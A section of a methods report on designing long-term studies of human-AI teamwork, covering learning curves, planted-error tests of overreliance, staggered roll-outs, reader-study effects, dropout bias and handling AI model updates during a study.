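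Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, write the comparison with newcomers as a formula. If *T*_long(*t*) is the average result in period *t* for people who have had the new version since the start, and *T*_new(*t*) is the average for people who get it for the first time in that period, the effect of user learning is

*δ*(*t*) = *T*_long(*t*) − *T*_new(*t*)

They propose a simpler estimate that needs only an ordinary experiment with a treated group, *T*, and a control group, *C*:

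*δ*(*t*) = [*T*(*t*) − *T*(1)] − [*C*(*t*) − *C*(1)]

This is a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the control group's change from the treated group's change over the same period. For the insurance workers, both formulas give 2.1 points if the control group stays at 75%.

The newcomer comparison and the difference-in-differences estimate give different answers if the AI changes. Suppose an update during the year adds 3 points to every user's score, so experienced users reach 82.9% and newcomers 80.8%. The newcomer comparison still gives 2.1 points, but the difference-in-differences estimate is 82.9 − 77.8, or 5.1 points, because it counts the AI's improvement as user learning. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate user learning from other changes in a treatment's effect, though they say seasonal changes rarely cause large distortions of this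 kind in practice. Frequent updates make the problem more serious for AI products. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for such changes with statistical models, so they changed the design of their experiments.

People can use a feature more without liking it. When Microsoft replaced an Outlook.com button on its news page with one that opened a mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that users expected the button to open Outlook.com and kept clicking in confusion. Researchers who count how often people consult an AI could also mistake confusion for approval, so they should measure the quality of the work as well.

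### Planted errors, unaided tests and staggered roll-outs

The four-group test gives one result at the end. To see when people start checking less, researchers also need to measure overreliance during the study, using cases where the researchers know the AI is wrong. If the AI makes obvious mistakes in the first week and subtle ones in the sixth, people will miss more mistakes in the sixth week even if they check just as carefully.

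Researchers can avoid this by preparing a set of errors and spreading them evenly over the study, as Zhang and colleagues did with one wrong prediction in every five. They can also give each participant the errors in a different random order, so that an especially hard one doesn't always fall in the same week. The error's position within each block should vary too, or people may learn when to expect a mistake.

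In a workplace, researchers could plant wrong advice on old claims whose outcome is already known, so that no customer suffers if the worker accepts it. They should plant few errors, because each one gives people more reason to check. If a worker handles 40 claims a day, one planted error a day raises the error rate by only 2.5 percentage points, and over six five-day weeks researchers get 30 chances to see whether that worker notices.

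Regular tests without the AI can show when skill begins to fade, but only if a control group takes them too. The four-week news study by Rani and colleagues had no control group. The tests also give workers practice. A worker tested weekly for a year gets 52 sessions of unaided work, which may preserve the skill that the researchers expect to decline. A better plan is to test each person rarely, with different people tested on different dates. With 120 people and six test dates, for example, 20 people could take the test on each date. Another group could take only the final test, to show how much the earlier tests had helped everyone else.

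Employers often want to give everyone the AI eventually. They can still learn a lot by introducing it to teams in a random order.

| Teams | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| B | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| C | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| D | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Suppose an employer introduces an AI to four groups of teams, one group every two weeks. At the start of week 7, group A has used the AI for six weeks, group B for four and group C for two, while group D is just starting. Comparing the groups that week gives four points on the learning curve, all from the same version of the AI. Each group needs many teams, because otherwise the effect of a good manager could be mistaken for the effect of experience. Every team has the AI by then, so the employer must keep some teams without it for longer to measure changes in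 unaided skill.

### Washout periods and the laboratory effect

Radiologists have long used reader studies, in which they interpret a fixed set of scans outside their normal work. The same radiologist often reads each scan twice, for example once with an AI and once without. Researchers usually leave a washout period of weeks or months between the readings so that she won't remember the scans. Half the radiologists start with one condition and half with the other.

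Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, left at least four months between readings of breast-screening scans. They also asked five other experts to read one set twice under identical conditions. The typical expert detected 70% of the cancers both times, so there was no sign that having seen the scans before helped, though five people are too few to rule out a small effect.

A washout period is less suitable for studying settled behaviour, because a few months without the AI may undo the habits that researchers want to measure. It is better to test people straight away on different scans of equal difficulty. But a gap can be useful for studying skill loss. If experienced users do badly just after they lose the AI and recover a month later without training, their poor performance probably came more from changed habits than from lost knowledge.

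People may also behave differently in a reader study than they do at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to re-read mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their results had differed less from one another. The setting may not be the only cause, because the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic, as Soh and colleagues note.

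Soh and colleagues kept the available information the same and found the opposite tendency. Their ten readers tended to score higher overall in the test than in the clinic, although the difference was significant for only a few of them. The choice of scans may explain this. Half of the sets contained ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten she had missed, which fixed her clinical detection rate at 50%. The other sets contained fewer missed cancers. Some of the misses were probably bad luck, so she would be likely to catch more cancers on a second reading.

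Neither study therefore gives a reliable way to convert test results into clinical ones. Up to 10% of the women in Soh and colleagues' test sets had cancer, compared with about 0.7% in ordinary screening, and a radiologist who knows she is being tested may look harder. In the four-group design, a formal test could likewise make complacent users start checking again. They would then do better in the test than at work, and the researchers would underestimate the harm from complacency. Mixing the test cases in with a worker's ordinary ones reduces this risk.

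### Fitting a curve to the results

With several measurements over time, researchers can estimate the settled level before people reach it. A common model is

*y*(*t*) = *y*∞ + (*y*₀ − *y*∞)*e*^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *y*₀ is the starting score, *y*∞ is the settled score, and *τ* is a time constant that determines how quickly the score moves from one to the other. The table shows a team that starts at 77.8% and settles at 85.3%, with a *τ* of two weeks.

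| Week | Share of the initial gap left | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 37% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 5% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 2% | 85.2% |

Hohnhold and colleagues found that curves of this kind described reasonably well how ad-clicking shifted after ten changes to Google's system. Their studies usually lasted about three months and measured averages over many people. A smooth average can hide individuals who change suddenly or not at all.

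Early data are weak evidence of where a curve will end. Suppose one team will eventually gain 4 points, with a time constant *τ* of two weeks, and another will gain 8 points, with a *τ* of four weeks. After two weeks, the teams will have gained 2.5 and 3.1 points. Researchers would have to detect that difference of 0.6 points to predict a final difference of 4.

Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day experiment in which the effect shrank at a rate of 1/3 per day, equivalent to a *τ* of three days. Difference-in-differences with two large groups gave an average estimate of 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. The newcomer comparison, which divided the same users into 14 small groups, gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which is too imprecise to be of much use. The newcomer comparison protects better against updates to the AI, but it needs many more people to estimate the rate precisely.

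The model can also be wrong. Under the earlier Bayesian formula for revising expectations, the remaining error is *S*/(*S* + *n*), where *S* is the weight of the starting expectation and *n* is the number of observations. Cutting the error to 5% therefore takes 19 times as many observations as halving it, whereas on an exponential curve it takes only about four times as long. If learning follows the Bayesian formula, a researcher who fits an exponential curve to early data will expect people to settle much sooner than they do.

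A flat stretch can also be misleading if a fast change and a slow one briefly cancel out. For example, a team might start at 78%, then gain 6 points from learning to use the AI, with a *τ* of two weeks, and lose 8 points from declining skill, with a *τ* of 26 weeks. The team's score would stay at about 82% from the fourth week to the sixth, then fall to about 77% by the end of the year. Tests without the AI would reveal the decline in skill long before the team's score fell below its starting level.

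Before calling behaviour settled, researchers should decide how much change they will accept, such as less than 1 point between two consecutive months. The whole confidence interval for the change then has to lie within that limit. Finding no statistically significant change isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a change of several points.

### Cost and dropout

Long studies need many participants because the effects of experience can be small. Suppose individual scores on the insurance test have a standard deviation of 8 points. Researchers need about 16 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point loss of skill. For the same chance of detecting the 2.1-point effect on work with the AI, they need about 228 in each group, or more than 900 in all. If a third of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit almost 1,400 at the start.

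Dropout can also bias the result. Imagine that 100 people start with the AI and 100 without it. After six weeks, everyone in the group without the AI takes the test, and they average 78%. Only 70 people in the AI group take it, and they average 82%, so the AI seems to add 4 points. If the 30 missing people would have averaged somewhere between 60% and 90%, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 6.4.

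Researchers can narrow this range by continuing to test people who have stopped using the AI. These people still belong to the group that received it, so their results help show what happens when an employer offers the AI to everyone. Leaving them out would limit the results to more enthusiastic users. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the same problem with websites, where people who have used a new feature on five different days are probably the most loyal visitors.

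It is also becoming harder to keep a control group without AI, as METR found when some developers refused to join its second experiment. In other jobs, people in the control group may use a chatbot on their own phones, which would make the effect of the employer's AI look smaller than it is. Researchers should at least ask participants about this and report the answers.

### When the AI changes during the study

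According to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, models stay at the top of the organisation's capability index for a median of about seven weeks. Employers don't switch to every new leader, so many workers keep the same model for longer. Others use products whose makers update them more often than every seven weeks.

Whether people have time to settle depends on how fast they adapt. After seven weeks, 3% of the initial gap would remain if the time constant *τ* were two weeks, and 42% if it were eight weeks. Skill loss is probably slower than this adaptation, so it may continue through many versions of the AI.

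If every new version brought people back to the beginning, their average distance from the settled level over each seven-week cycle would be 28% of the initial gap with the shorter *τ* and 67% with the longer one. The slower group would never get close to the settled level, so their average performance across several versions would be a better guide to what the employer can expect. An update probably makes only some of people's knowledge out of date, though, so they would usually be closer to the settled level than in this calculation.

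Researchers can keep the same version of the AI throughout the study if its maker allows it. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the version may be obsolete by the time they appear. Alternatively, researchers can let the AI change, record the date of each update and test newcomers at the same time as experienced users. They then have to run each version by itself on the test cases, because complementarity depends on how well the AI scores alone. They could also delay an update for a random half of the users to find out whether it helps experienced users as much as newcomers.

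### Cheaper options

The cheapest way to study experienced users is to recruit people who already use the AI at work and compare them with newcomers on the same cases. However, people who found the AI useless have probably stopped using it, which weakens the comparison. Comparing two offices that got the AI a year apart reduces this problem, as long as the workers had no say in the timing and the offices were similar beforehand.

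A longer familiarization period also helps. Suppose a user's starting expectation of the AI's accuracy carries as much weight as 40 observations. After 30 cases with feedback, 57% of her initial error remains, compared with 17% after 200 cases. Practising on 200 cases might take a day. But a day of practice can't reproduce slower changes, such as loss of skill, and without feedback it might not correct her expectation at all.

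With almost no extra work, researchers can report results by block, giving separate scores for the first ten, middle ten and last ten of 30 cases instead of one average. The cases have to be in random order, or a block may look better only because its cases were easier. People working without the AI need the same breakdown because they also learn and get tired. With 100 participants and an accuracy of about 80%, the change from the first block to the last has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points, so one study will detect only large changes. A meta-analysis could detect smaller ones if many studies published their results this way.

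### What to check in a published short study

In their evaluation card, Ma and colleagues ask researchers to state how long an evaluation lasted and classify it as immediate, short-term or long-term. Their examples of short-term evaluations include ten minutes spent on a poem and a one-hour usability study, so the category alone doesn't give readers enough detail.

| What to look for | Why it matters |
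|---|---|
| Participants' earlier use of this AI | An expert at the task may still be a beginner with the tool |
| Number of cases, and whether people learned the right answers | Without feedback, more cases may not improve their judgement of the AI |
| Number and timing of the AI's errors | A rate of overreliance based on three errors is very uncertain |
| Scores by block, with and without the AI | If scores are still changing at the end, the average does not describe settled behaviour |
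| A test without the AI afterwards | Good assisted scores can hide a fall in unaided performance |
| The AI's own score on the same cases | Without it, nobody can calculate complementarity |
| People who left or whom the researchers excluded | Unequal losses can create or hide a difference between groups |
| Version of the AI and dates of the study | Later users may have an AI that makes different mistakes |
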